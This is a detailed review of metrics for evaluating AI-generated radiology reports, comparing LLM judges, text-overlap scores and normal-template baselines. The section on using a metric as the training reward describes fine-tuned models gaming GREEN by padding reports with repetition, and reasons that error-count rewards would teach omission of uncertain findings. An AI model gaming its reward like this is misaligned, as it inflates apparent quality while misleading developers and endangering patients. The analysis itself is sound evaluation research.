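In the first stage, an LLM splits each report into findings, the smallest statements that could matter clinically. It marks each finding as normal or abnormal and notes the side of the body, any measurement and any change since an earlier scan. It then assigns one of four tiers: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The tier of a normal finding depends on the clinical question it answers. "No pulmonary embolism" (no clot in the lung's arteries) is critical if the doctor ordered the scan to look for one, but a normal finding that answers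 no clinical question is routine.

In the second stage, the LLM matches findings about the same structure and abnormality. The matching is many-to-many, so "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" in one report can match separate statements about the right and left sides in the other. Contradictory statements also match, because otherwise "moderate edema" in one report and "no edema" in the other would count as two errors, a missed finding and an invented one.

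The third stage uses fixed rules and the LLM to compare each matched pair on ten attributes, such as location, severity and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management. The table shows the main parts of an example by Corbière and colleagues, in which the doctor wanted to rule out an embolism.

| Reference | Model's report | Result | Tier | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
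| No pulmonary embolism | (not mentioned) | Missing | Critical | Yes |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Contradicted | Urgent | Yes |
| (not mentioned) | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Unsupported | Urgent | Yes |
| Moderate bilateral pleural effusions | Small right and moderate left effusions | Minor difference | Notable | No |
| Stable thoracic spondylosis (wear of the spine) | Worsening thoracic spondylosis | Major difference | Routine | No |

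The main score is the number of significant errors per report:

sER(r, c) = Σₑ 1[σ(e) ∈ {critical, urgent, notable}]

Here r is the reference, c is the model's report, and the sum runs over all errors e. σ(e) is the error's tier, and the bracket equals 1 if the tier is one of the three listed and 0 otherwise. An error in a matched pair takes the higher of the two tiers, so "no edema" is an urgent error when the reference reports an urgent edema, even though "no edema" by itself would be routine. The example has an sER of 3. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit.

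Under one rule, leaving out a routine normal statement is not an error, because hospitals' house styles differ on whether to include such statements. Adding a normal statement that the reference doesn't have isn't an error either. By these rules, the report from the earlier example, "The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion", should have no errors against either radiologist's reference on a routine X-ray, although its word-based F1 was 0.80 against one and 0.15 against the other. If the doctor has asked about free air, however, leaving out "no free air" counts as a significant error. Whether an omission counts as style or content therefore depends on the clinical question, and the metric can make this distinction only if it receives the question.

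The metric is stricter with abnormal findings. It counts anything the reference doesn't mention as absent, so if the radiologist left out a real nodule, a model that reports it gets an error.

### Agreement with radiologists

To check such a metric, researchers compare how it ranks reports with how radiologists rank them. They usually measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of reports and about 0 if they are unrelated. ReXVal is a common test set with 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR. Each reference has four candidate reports from other patients, and six radiologists counted the errors in each candidate.

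In ReXVal, style and findings vary together, so a metric can score well by tracking either. Corbière and colleagues built a second test, MetricEval-BodyCT, that separates them. For each of 100 reports on CT scans of the chest or abdomen, a language model wrote three new versions in a single reporting style and inserted zero to seven errors in each. The three versions differ in their errors but have the same typical length. Two radiologists read each version without knowing which errors the model had inserted.

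| Score | τ with total errors, ReXVal | τ with total errors, MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Number of words in the candidate | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.02 |

On ReXVal, the number of words in a report predicts the radiologists' error counts slightly better than RadGraph-F1 does. Some of a metric's agreement with the radiologists on ReXVal may therefore reflect only length, although developers have often cited that agreement as evidence that a metric measures clinical content.

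On the CT test, the word count becomes useless, as intended, and the text metrics also fall almost to zero. Reporting style differs from one study to the next, so a text metric's score depends mainly on how far the style is from the reference, which has nothing to do with the errors. This is strong evidence that these metrics respond much more to style than to a handful of wrong findings. The type of scan also changes, which may partly explain GREEN's fall, since its developers trained it mostly on chest X-rays, but BLEU and ROUGE-L are not specialised for any type of scan.

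RadMatch's lead is less impressive than it looks in the table. Its score is a count of errors, like the radiologists' judgement, whereas GREEN's score is a ratio. When Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, used GREEN's plain error count on ReXVal, the correlation was 0.79, the same as RadMatch's. Corbière and colleagues also asked their LLM for the number of significant errors in a single request, without the three stages, and this did about as well on ReXVal (0.81) and better on the CT test's total errors (0.66). The advantage of the stages is that they produce a record someone can check.

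Three radiologists checked the record for 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but they saw RadMatch's decisions first, which may have made them more inclined to agree. RadMatch was less reliable at judging which errors were significant. Of 100 errors that it called significant, the radiologists kept 75 and downgraded most of the rest to insignificant. Radiologists also disagree with each other about significance. On the CT test, two radiologists' counts of significant errors had a τ of only 0.40. RadMatch's τ with the radiologists for significant errors was 0.45, so it agreed with them about as well as another radiologist would.

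### Twenty-three models against a template

Corbière and colleagues then scored 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models on seven public datasets. For each dataset, they built a normal template from the most common normal reports or sentences in the training data and used it unchanged for every test patient. They also scored an empty report, which misses every finding. The table shows selected results.

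| Report | Significant errors | Missed or contradicted | Unsupported | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray)** | | | | |
| CheXagent-2 3B | 2.08 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.277 |
| MAIRA-2 | 2.28 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 0.292 |
| Normal template | 2.53 | 2.48 | 0.05 | 0.208 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 2.62 | 1.78 | 0.84 | 0.161 |
| MedGemma 4B | 2.80 | 1.88 | 0.92 | 0.155 |
| Empty report | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
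| **CT-RATE (chest CT)** | | | | |
| NV-Reason-CT | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
| Empty report | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Normal template | 2.11 | 1.85 | 0.26 | 0.448 |
| HoloCT-4B | 2.19 | 1.59 | 0.60 | 0.421 |

Three X-ray models beat the template by a statistically significant margin on MIMIC-CXR, and three did on CheXpert Plus, a Stanford dataset with only 62 usable test cases. None did on IU X-ray, the dataset Pino and colleagues had used to test their constant report six years earlier. Of the 41 CT runs across four datasets, two beat the template, one tied with it, and 38 were significantly worse.

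A model can use the image and still lose to the template. MedGemma 4B correctly reported 34% of the significant findings on MIMIC-CXR, while the template reported 13%, but MedGemma lost because it also made 0.92 unsupported claims per report. Other models do seem to guess findings rather than read them from the image. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) in 57% of the CT-RATE patients whose reference report mentions it and in 49% of those whose reference report doesn't. Another CT model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference report describes a prostate.

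Text metrics also rank the template high. The next table gives its rank among the 10 or 11 models, counting the template, tested on each CT dataset.

| Score | Merlin-CT | AMOS-MM | CT-RATE | CTRG-Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 4 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| GREEN | 4 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| Significant errors (RadMatch) | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
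| Recall of significant findings (RadMatch) | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| CheXbert-F1 | – | – | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |

A high rank for the template usually suggests that a metric rewards style. But RadMatch's error count also ranks it high, so the rank alone isn't enough to show this. Comparing the template with an empty report helps. On CTRG-Chest, both have 2.39 significant errors, so the template's normal sentences don't reduce its error count, and it does well only because the models make so many false claims. On ROUGE-L, the empty report scores 0 and the template scores 0.518, all of which comes from house style and common normal statements.

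None of the models had trained on CTRG-Chest's reports, and their best ROUGE-L score was 0.184, about a third of the template's score. This dataset is an extreme case because its reports are machine translations with unusual wording.

AMOS-MM, a set of abdominal scans, allows a similar comparison between two models. HoloCT-8B had trained on reports from this dataset, including those for 315 of the 399 test cases, while NV-Reason-CT had not. HoloCT-8B's ROUGE-L was about twice as high (0.334 to 0.158), but it made more significant errors per report (3.65 to 2.79). The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the training reports, but it shows that a model can score much higher on text similarity while its reports have worse content.

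Even RadMatch, which removes credit for wording, gives the template some credit for its normal statements on chest X-rays. On IU X-ray, the template has 0.38 significant errors per report, compared with 0.65 for the empty report, and its recall of significant findings is 43%. About half of the significant findings in those references are pertinent negatives, and stock sentences such as "no pneumothorax" match many of them without anyone looking at the image.

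### Other ways to score findings

GREEN, the LLM judge by Ostmeier and colleagues, uses a language model that they trained on GPT-4's assessments of 100,000 pairs of reports. It counts the findings that match and looks for six kinds of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. The score is

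GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

and is 0 if nothing matches. Differences in wording shouldn't matter, but the number of findings that a hospital likes to list does. Suppose a model misses a pneumothorax and gets everything else right. If the reference has two other findings, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. If the radiologist also listed seven normal structures and the model did the same, the score is 9/10. The patient and the mistake are the same in both cases. GREEN clearly does give credit for normal statements, because a template that contains nothing else would otherwise score zero, and it ranked first on three of the four CT datasets.

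Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, avoid this by leaving normal findings out of the score altogether, on the grounds that radiologists' styles differ too much in which ones they mention. Each abnormal finding has a weight: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but not urgently, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if it is expected or harmless, such as a calcified aorta in a 75-year-old. For scores of zero or more, the formula is

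CRIMSON = (C − E) / W

where C is the credit for correctly reported findings, E is the weight of false ones and W is the total weight of the reference's findings. A finding with a significant mistake in a detail, such as the wrong side, gets partial credit. Suppose the reference has an urgent pneumothorax and a moderate effusion, so W = 1.5. A model that reports the pneumothorax, misses the effusion and invents a nodule with a weight of 0.5 gets (1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.33. Negative results go through a second formula that keeps them above −1.

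A normal template would score 0 on this scale for a patient with a significant abnormality. The idea is that a radiologist starts from such a template, so a draft with a negative score would take more work to correct than the template. But the template scores 1 for a patient whose reference report has no abnormal findings that carry weight, so it would average 0.60 on a test set with 60% such patients. Most aspects of house style don't affect the score, but its average still depends on how many patients are healthy, so developers should publish the template's average next to the model's.

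Ignoring normal findings also means ignoring pertinent negatives. If a scan was ordered to check for an embolism and there was none, CRIMSON does not penalise a report for leaving that out. RadMatch does, but it relies on its significance tiers, which radiologists corrected more than any other part of its output. On four groups of ReXVal candidates, CRIMSON's τ with significant errors was higher than GREEN's in two and slightly lower in the other two, so dropping normal findings had no clear effect. Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases with three radiologists, and CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all of them while GREEN did so in 10. Those cases illustrate the principles behind CRIMSON's design, so a large lead was to be expected.

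*RadSEM* counts normal findings but gives them little weight. An LLM rewrites both reports as lists of single-finding sentences and matches the sentences that could be true together. Ordinary code then computes one F1 score for abnormal findings and one for normal findings, and weights them 0.9 and 0.1 in the final score. When both reports are entirely normal, the normal F1 score gets the full weight, so a habit of listing more or fewer normal structures could again affect the result.

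RadSEM was tested on 2,448 real reports with deliberate errors at five levels of severity. It ranked the levels with an average τ of 0.957, compared with 0.525 for GREEN. However, the errors were changes to the same kind of single-finding sentences that RadSEM extracts, and GPT-5 both wrote the altered reports and did RadSEM's matching. The test included no error counts from radiologists.

Another approach is to remove free wording before scoring. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, had models write structured reports and compared them with references in the same format. They trained a classifier, SRR-BERT, to recognise 55 diseases in individual statements and computed F1 on its labels. For the Impression, one model, CheXagent, scored 50.6 on this measure and only 7.0 on BLEU. So even with a shared structure, wording still differs enough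 to make BLEU nearly useless. A fixed structure removes differences in headings and order, but radiologists can still differ in how much they mention under each heading. F1 on disease labels also doesn't measure whether a model got a nodule's size right.

How far GREEN and CRIMSON really ignore wording is a matter for experiments that rewrite the references.

### When the metric becomes the reward

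A metric that works well for comparing finished models may fail once developers train a model to maximise it. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CheXagent with GREEN as the judge. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the reports that the judge scores higher. They published GREEN scores with and without an adjustment for length.

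| CheXagent | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | Adjusted for length | GREEN, CheXpert Plus | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.249 | 0.218 | 0.248 | 0.202 |
| After DPO | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.322 | 0.222 |
| After DPO with a length control | 0.320 | 0.288 | 0.330 | 0.268 |

On CheXpert Plus, ordinary DPO raised GREEN by 0.074 but the adjusted score by only 0.020. On MIMIC-CXR, the gains were 0.076 and 0.045. According to Corbière and colleagues, training with GREEN as the judge made reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly by repeating statements. Repetition adds no information, so this part of the gain comes from style. GREEN's formula can reward repetition. A report with three matches and two errors scores 0.60, but if the judge counts each correct statement twice, it scores 6/8, or 0.75.

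The third row of the table suggests that the problem can be fixed. When Hein and colleagues controlled for length during training, GREEN rose about as much as before and the adjusted score rose more. The remaining gain may not all come from content, because GREEN was used both in training and to score the results.

RadMatch is harder to inflate by repetition, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again. Corbière and colleagues tested this by duplicating every candidate report in ReXVal. GREEN rose by 0.08 on average, while RadMatch's error count changed by 0.02, within the margin of error. Adding five stock normal sentences raised that error count by 0.08, and adding three hedged abnormal statements raised it by 2.3.

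These tests used fixed tricks, but a model in training can find new ones. The formula for significant errors suggests one. Suppose a doubtful finding has probability p of being in the reference. A model that mentions it makes 1 − p errors on average, and a model that omits it makes p. The model therefore minimises the count by mentioning only findings that are more likely than not to be in the reference. A doctor would want to know about a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, but training on this score would teach the model to omit it, and its reports could drift towards the normal template.

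Developers could reduce this effect by giving false claims a lower weight, w, than missed findings. The threshold is then w/(1 + w), or 20% for a weight of 0.25. In the CT results, 2 of the 41 runs beat the template at equal weights, and 13 do at a weight of 0.25. The claim that most CT models are worse than a template therefore depends partly on how much harm a false alarm does, though most still don't beat it at the lower weight.

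### What beating the template leaves open

A model that beats the template must be using some information about the patient. That information usually comes from the image, but several of the X-ray models also received the indication, which is the doctor's reason for requesting the X-ray. If the indication mentions a known effusion, a model can report it without using the image. Shuffling the images between patients while leaving each indication with its own patient would separate the effect of the image from that of the indication.

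Even if a fine-tuned model scores clearly higher than the template, that doesn't show that its gain from fine-tuning came from better content. In the invented example with the four scores, the old model scored 0.20 and the fine-tuned model 0.30, and about three quarters of the difference came from style. If a template scored 0.25 on the same metric, fine-tuning would have moved the model from below the template to above it, mostly by changing how it writes.

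A more direct approach is to count significant errors before and after fine-tuning, with the same LLM as the judge. Keeping the judge fixed is important because capable judges that agree equally well with radiologists found between 1.40 and 1.62 errors per report on ReXVal. Two versions of MedGemma allow a similar comparison, although the second isn't simply a fine-tuned copy of the first. From MedGemma 4B to MedGemma 1.5 4B, significant errors on MIMIC-CXR fell from 2.80 to 2.62 per report, and recall of significant findings rose from 34% to 38%. If Google tested these same checkpoints, the rise in RadGraph-F1 from 21.9 to 27.2 went with a real but modest improvement in content. The two scales have no common unit, so the fall of 0.18 errors can't be converted into a share of the 5.3-point rise.

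## Rewriting experiments that keep the findings and change the writing

Counting errors with a fixed judge shows whether a model's reports became more accurate, but not how much of a rise in RadGraph-F1 or GREEN came from style. Estimating that requires knowing how those scores change when only the writing changes. Two groups have tested this on chest X-ray reports by having a language model rewrite the references, then scoring the same candidate reports against both versions. If the rewrite kept the findings, any difference in a candidate's score comes from how the reference presents them.

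### Six hospitals and one common style

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) used 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. The American reports were long and often had subsections. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations, such as "r/o" for "rule out". Machine translation of the German reports into English left odd words such as "delineable".

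GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, following one sample report, to make a standardised reference. It then changed a few lines to introduce errors, for example by stating that a condition was absent when it was present. The altered report simulated the output of a good but flawed model trained on MIMIC-CXR. Each metric scored the altered report twice, once against the hospital's original report and once against the standardised reference.

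In the example below, the original reference is a real text from the Saudi hospital and describes a strip of collapsed lung. The other two texts are invented.

| Text | Wording | Word F1 with the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | Left upper lobe atelectatic band otherwise unremarkable study. | 0.23 |
| Standardised reference | There is a band of atelectasis in the left upper lobe. The heart and remaining lungs are normal. | 0.94 |
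| Candidate | There is a band of atelectasis in the right upper lobe. The heart and remaining lungs are normal. | – |

The candidate names the wrong side in both comparisons, but it scores four times as high when the reference shares its style.

Two physicians also counted the errors in the candidates, so Banerjee and colleagues could compare each metric's ranking of a hospital's reports with the physicians' ranking. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and negative if the metric tends to rank reports with more errors as better. The table gives averages over the six hospitals. A negative t means the candidates scored better when the styles matched.

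| Metric | Mean t | Mean ρ, original references | Mean ρ, standardised references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −29.7 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| BLEU-2 | −27.2 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | −22.2 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| RadCliQ-v0 | −20.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| RadGraph-F1 | −13.7 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| CheXbert similarity | −6.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | −1.1 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The first six metrics gave significantly better scores for matching styles at every hospital. FineRadScore, the only one that uses a large language model as the judge, showed no significant difference at any hospital and was the only one with a positive correlation at all six. Its correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 using the original references and from 0.52 to 0.78 using the standardised ones. Banerjee and colleagues write that standardising raised the correlation at every hospital, but their detailed figures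 show that it fell in Saudi Arabia, from 0.60 to 0.52.

With only 40 reports per hospital, a change of that size could easily be chance, and so could most correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. The averages are a bit more informative, and standardising the references improved all seven. BLEU-2's correlation still stayed negative at every hospital, perhaps partly because of report length. A long report gives GPT-4 more lines in which to insert errors, but it also has more lines left intact, so it can contain more errors and still share a larger proportion of its words with the reference.

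### Why the differences were so large

This design exaggerates how closely a real model's style would match the reference. GPT-4 was told to keep the lines it didn't change "exactly the same", so most of each candidate is a word-for-word copy of the standardised reference. A fine-tuned model can learn a hospital's favourite phrases, but it can't copy a reference it doesn't see. The experiment therefore shows the effect of replacing near-identical wording with wording in a different style, which is a bigger change than fine-tuning normally produces.

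*ReEvalMed* (2025) contains 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports that clinicians checked. When the differences in a pair don't matter clinically, the texts often include only the changed passage, so that unchanged text can't raise a metric's score.

The t-values also say little about the size of the effect. For 40 pairs of scores,

t = d̄ / (s / √40)

where d̄ is the average difference between the two scores and s is the standard deviation of the differences. A t of −27.2 means that the average difference was about 4.3 times its standard deviation, so nearly every candidate's score must have moved in the same direction. It could have moved by 0.03 or by 0.3. To estimate a style share, a developer would need d̄ itself.

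The human checks also have weaknesses. An internal medicine physician and a radiology resident each counted the errors in half of the candidates, so most had a single reader. One expert checked whether standardisation had kept the content, but only in 10 of the 240 reports. GPT-4 was told to make its "best guess" at unclear abbreviations, and a wrong guess would have changed the findings as well as the style. The set of metrics dates from 2024 and omits GREEN and CRIMSON.

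### A judge that ignores most paraphrases

The exception, *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to compare the candidate with the reference and list the fewest line-by-line corrections that would make their content agree. Each correction deletes, rewrites or inserts a line and comes with a rating of its clinical severity. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences in style and five worked examples. In the six-hospital test, the score was the number of lines that needed correcting.

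They also gave the judge pairs of reports with the same meaning, so the right number of corrections was zero. Radiologists had checked the paraphrases.

| Candidate compared with the reference | Corrections per report, GPT-4 | Corrections per report, Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| Same sentences in a different order | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrased | 0.75 | 3.5 |

The judge rated most of these false corrections as too minor to act on. They would still distort a plain count, because an extra 0.75 corrections would be noticeable next to the 2.8 or so errors per candidate that physicians counted in the six-hospital test.

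This doesn't necessarily contradict the lack of a significant effect in the earlier table. Banerjee and colleagues used a strict threshold because they ran 42 comparisons, and a difference of less than one line per report could easily have fallen short of it. FineRadScore's t was negative at all six hospitals, which would happen once in 64 times if style made no difference and each sign were a coin toss. GPT-4 is probably slightly sensitive to style in this role. Claude 3 Opus was much more sensitive with the same instructions, so a developer can't assume that a judge ignores style just because it is a large language model.

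### Twelve ways to rewrite a reference

Standardising a report changes its headings, vocabulary and level of detail at once, so the result can't show which of them affected the score. Jeong and colleagues developed REREF, a method that changes one reporting convention at a time. To do this, they divide the four dimensions of their taxonomy into eight axes.

| Dimension | Axis | Example of the difference |
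|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Structure | A heading for each body region, or continuous prose |
| Organisation | Section assignment | Comparison with an earlier X-ray in the Findings, or only in the Impression |
| Completeness | Findings scope | Every normal structure, or mainly the abnormal findings |
| Granularity | Anatomical | A nodule in the "right upper lobe anterior segment", or in the right lung |
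| Granularity | Quantitative | A breathing tube ending "6.2 cm above the carina", or "appropriately sited" |
| Language | Terminology | "Bones are intact", or "Osseous structures are within normal limits" |
| Language | Hedging | "consistent with", or "likely represents" |
| Language | Negation | "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion", or "Pleural spaces are clear" |

Four of the axes allow rewrites in both directions, such as from headings to prose and from prose to headings. The other four allow rewrites in one direction, for a total of 12 types of rewrite.

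REREF uses two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, a generator and a verifier. The generator receives a reference, a description of one axis with examples, and instructions to change as little else as possible. The verifier checks whether the rewrite made the intended change and whether the diagnosis and the treatment it implies are unchanged. If either check fails, the generator tries again, up to five times. The verifier also identifies rewrites to skip because they would require inventing facts.

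A verifier built on the same model as the generator may overlook the same mistakes, so 13 board-certified radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of originals and rewrites, 10 for each combination of rewrite and dataset. At least two radiologists judged each pair, and a third and if necessary a fourth settled disagreements. They rated 89.4% of the pairs as equivalent and 9.4% as having a minor discrepancy that wouldn't affect treatment. The other six pairs (1.2%) had a major discrepancy. In a separate check, 92.7% of the rewrites looked at least as realistic as the original.

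This check is far more thorough than the one behind the six-hospital test. But the radiologists were instructed that a report with precise measurements is equivalent to one with words such as "moderate", and that a full list of normal findings is equivalent to a report of the key abnormalities. These instructions partly determined the result, because radiologists who might have objected to such changes in general had little room to do so.

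An example in the generator's instructions shows why this can matter. It treats "No evidence of intraabdominal free air" and "Visualized upper abdomen is normal" as equivalent. They are for most patients, but for the woman with abdominal pain whose doctor asked about free air, the first sentence answers the question directly and the second leaves the doctor to infer the answer. The reviewers saw the reason for each exam and could have flagged such a case, but with only 40 pairs for each kind of rewrite, they may not have seen many.

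### How far each metric moves

Jeong and colleagues had nine models write the Findings section for 13,533 exams from four datasets, which gives 36 combinations of model and dataset. They scored each model's reports against the original references and against each set of rewrites. For each combination and metric, they divided the average change in score by the standard deviation of the metric's 36 original scores. A value of 1 means that rewriting the references changed a model's score by as much as scores typically vary across models and datasets.

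For each kind of rewrite, they then computed the interquartile range (IQR) of the 36 changes, which is the width of the range containing their middle half. The table gives the mean and maximum IQR across all kinds of rewrite. RaTEScore extracts medical terms from both reports and compares their embeddings, so near-synonyms can count as partial matches.

| Metric | Mean IQR | Maximum IQR |
|---|---|---|
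| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

The two LLM judges are the most stable, and on average CRIMSON is about nine times as stable as RadGraph-F1. Google reported MedGemma's gain in RadGraph-F1, so this supports Google's view that style had a large effect on those scores. CRIMSON's low figures make sense because it leaves out normal findings. As with FineRadScore, using another underlying language model might give different results.

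An IQR measures how unevenly a rewrite affects the 36 scores. If a rewrite lowered every score by the same amount, however large, the IQR would be zero. The IQR is relevant to fine-tuning gains because a rewrite changes a gain only if it affects the scores before and after fine-tuning differently. However, part of the unevenness comes from differences between the datasets, so the IQR doesn't measure the likely effect on one model's gain.

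Some of the sensitivity also comes from scoring only the Findings. Moving a comparison from the Findings to the Impression keeps it in the full report but removes it from the scored text, so a metric that responds to the move correctly reflects that the Findings contain less. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the result for section assignment, one of the two axes on which they say CRIMSON varied noticeably. They kept the setup because most evaluations score the Findings alone. They also rewrote each reference only once, without the second rewrite that would cancel out traces of o3's own style.

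In one IU X-ray case, rewriting the reference report lowered CheXagent's GREEN score from 0.833 to 0. CheXagent's report missed a granuloma, a small old scar, in the left lung, but correctly ruled out other problems in the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The original score of 0.833 is what the formula gives for five matched findings and one significant error. The rewrite condensed the reference's normal findings into a broader statement, which GREEN did not match with anything in CheXagent's report.

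Radiologists had confirmed that the two references were equivalent, so the report was equally accurate in both comparisons. A metric that measures accuracy shouldn't give it a good score against one reference and zero, the worst possible score, against the other. It isn't obvious which score is fairer, because a doctor who cares mainly about abnormal findings might prefer the zero.

### Why terse models gain from merged terms

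Rewriting the references improves some models' scores and worsens others'. On the ReXGradient dataset, Jeong and colleagues replaced separate anatomical terms with broader ones. For example, "The heart size and mediastinal contours are within normal limits" became "Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". "Cardiomediastinal" covers the heart and the mediastinum, which is the space between the lungs. MedVersa's RadCliQ-v1 score improved by 0.07, and MedGemma 4B's worsened by 0.13.

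MedVersa writes tersely and uses "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on this dataset. MedGemma usually lists the heart and mediastinum separately and uses the word in 0.7%. RadCliQ includes RadGraph-F1, which requires exact matches between terms. A simplified hand count shows how this requirement affects two models that both recognise a normal heart and mediastinum.

| Model's terms | F1 with separate terms in the reference (heart, size, mediastinal, contours, normal) | F1 with merged terms in the reference (cardiomediastinal, silhouette, normal) |
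|---|---|---|
| cardiomediastinal, silhouette, normal | 2/8 = 0.25 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| heart, size, mediastinal, contours, normal | 10/10 = 1.00 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The two models are equally correct, and each gets the top score from the radiologist who shares its habit. The real effects were much smaller than in this example, partly because a report contains many other findings. The rewrite was possible for only about 29% of the exams, and the changes of 0.07 and 0.13 are averages over those exams.

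### When the better model changes

On MIMIC-CXR, the models Libra and CheXOne ranked first and third by RadCliQ-v1. After the rewrite that condensed normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Across all 12 kinds of rewrite, Libra was significantly better than CheXOne in two, significantly worse in six, and statistically tied with it in four. A developer who chose between them by their scores against the original references would have chosen Libra largely because of how one hospital writes its reports.

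Most comparisons were more stable than this one. Testing nine models on four datasets gives 144 comparisons between pairs of models. Jeong and colleagues counted how often a rewrite reversed the order of a pair and also changed the statistical conclusion, for example from a significant lead to a tie. For a typical rewrite, this happened in 7.6% of the comparisons with RadGraph-F1, 7.0% with RadCliQ-v1 and 4.7% with RaTEScore. It was rare with CRIMSON and CheXbert-F1. Large differences between models therefore usually remain after a change in reporting conventions, but small ones may not.

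Real hospitals differ in several conventions at once, so Jeong and colleagues invented a minimalist radiologist, who condenses normal findings and uses broad anatomical terms, and a maximalist, who does the opposite. Combining rewrites generally changed the rankings more than a single rewrite did, but the effects were not additive. With CRIMSON, the minimalist's two habits reversed 6.2% of the comparisons. Adding explicit statements such as "no pneumothorax" lowered that to 4.9%, probably because it restored some of the detail the first two rewrites had removed.

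### Rewriting the model's reports instead

A developer can also leave the references alone and rewrite the model's output. *CTest-Metric* describes such a test on seven models trained on chest CT reports from the CT-RATE dataset. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, rephrased the models' reports with instructions to keep the clinical meaning. Scores on text metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE fell for every model, by 1% to 49%. Changes in RadGraph-F1 ranged from −42% to +69%. The most stable metrics were GREEN and CRG, which compares labels for abnormalities.

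This experiment comes closer to measuring how much of the score comes from style, because it measures how much a trained model's score drops when the model stops writing like its training reports. Scores on the text metrics drop by up to about half. But nobody independently checked that the rewrites kept the findings, and a small language model could easily have dropped or changed some. Where the original score was low, even a small drop can also be a large percentage.

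The same experiments show that a metric isn't necessarily good just because its scores stay stable when reports are rephrased. CRG's scores hardly changed under rephrasing, but they correlated negatively with clinical experts' ratings of 175 reports on which the metrics disagreed. GREEN had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings. When a language model inserted multiple errors into correct reports, GREEN fell by 0.61 and BERTScore by only 0.02. A metric that gave every report the same score would pass any rewriting test, so a matching test with real errors is also needed.

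### From the metric to one model's gain

None of these experiments separates a gain from fine-tuning into the part due to style and the part due to correctness. Banerjee's group used artificial candidates, and the other two tests compared metrics or finished models. No published radiology study appears to have compared one model before and after fine-tuning and measured how much of its gain remains when only the style changes. Li and colleagues had the two versions of MedGemma needed for this test, but they didn't rewrite any reports.

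Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest available evidence in *Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling for Longitudinal Chest X-ray Reports*, which is about how to choose the best of several reports that a model writes for the same X-ray. As a baseline, they chose a report at random, both with a plain prompt and with a prompt that contained five random reports from the training data and an instruction to match their style. The five reports were about other patients, and the models' weights didn't change, so the examples couldn't make a model better at seeing an abnormality in the new image. The table shows the baseline scores for the Findings.

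| Model | RadGraph-F1, plain prompt | RadGraph-F1, five examples | CheXbert-F1, plain prompt | CheXbert-F1, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.070 | 0.092 | 0.352 | 0.357 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.097 | 0.117 | 0.375 | 0.373 |
| Mistral Small | 0.052 | 0.096 | 0.341 | 0.428 |

For the two Gemini models, RadGraph-F1 rose by 31% and 21% while agreement on disease labels barely changed, as one would expect if the examples mainly changed the style. For Mistral Small, both scores rose considerably, so the examples probably also affected which conditions the model mentioned. They could have done this without improving its reading of the image, for instance by showing which conditions radiologists usually comment on.

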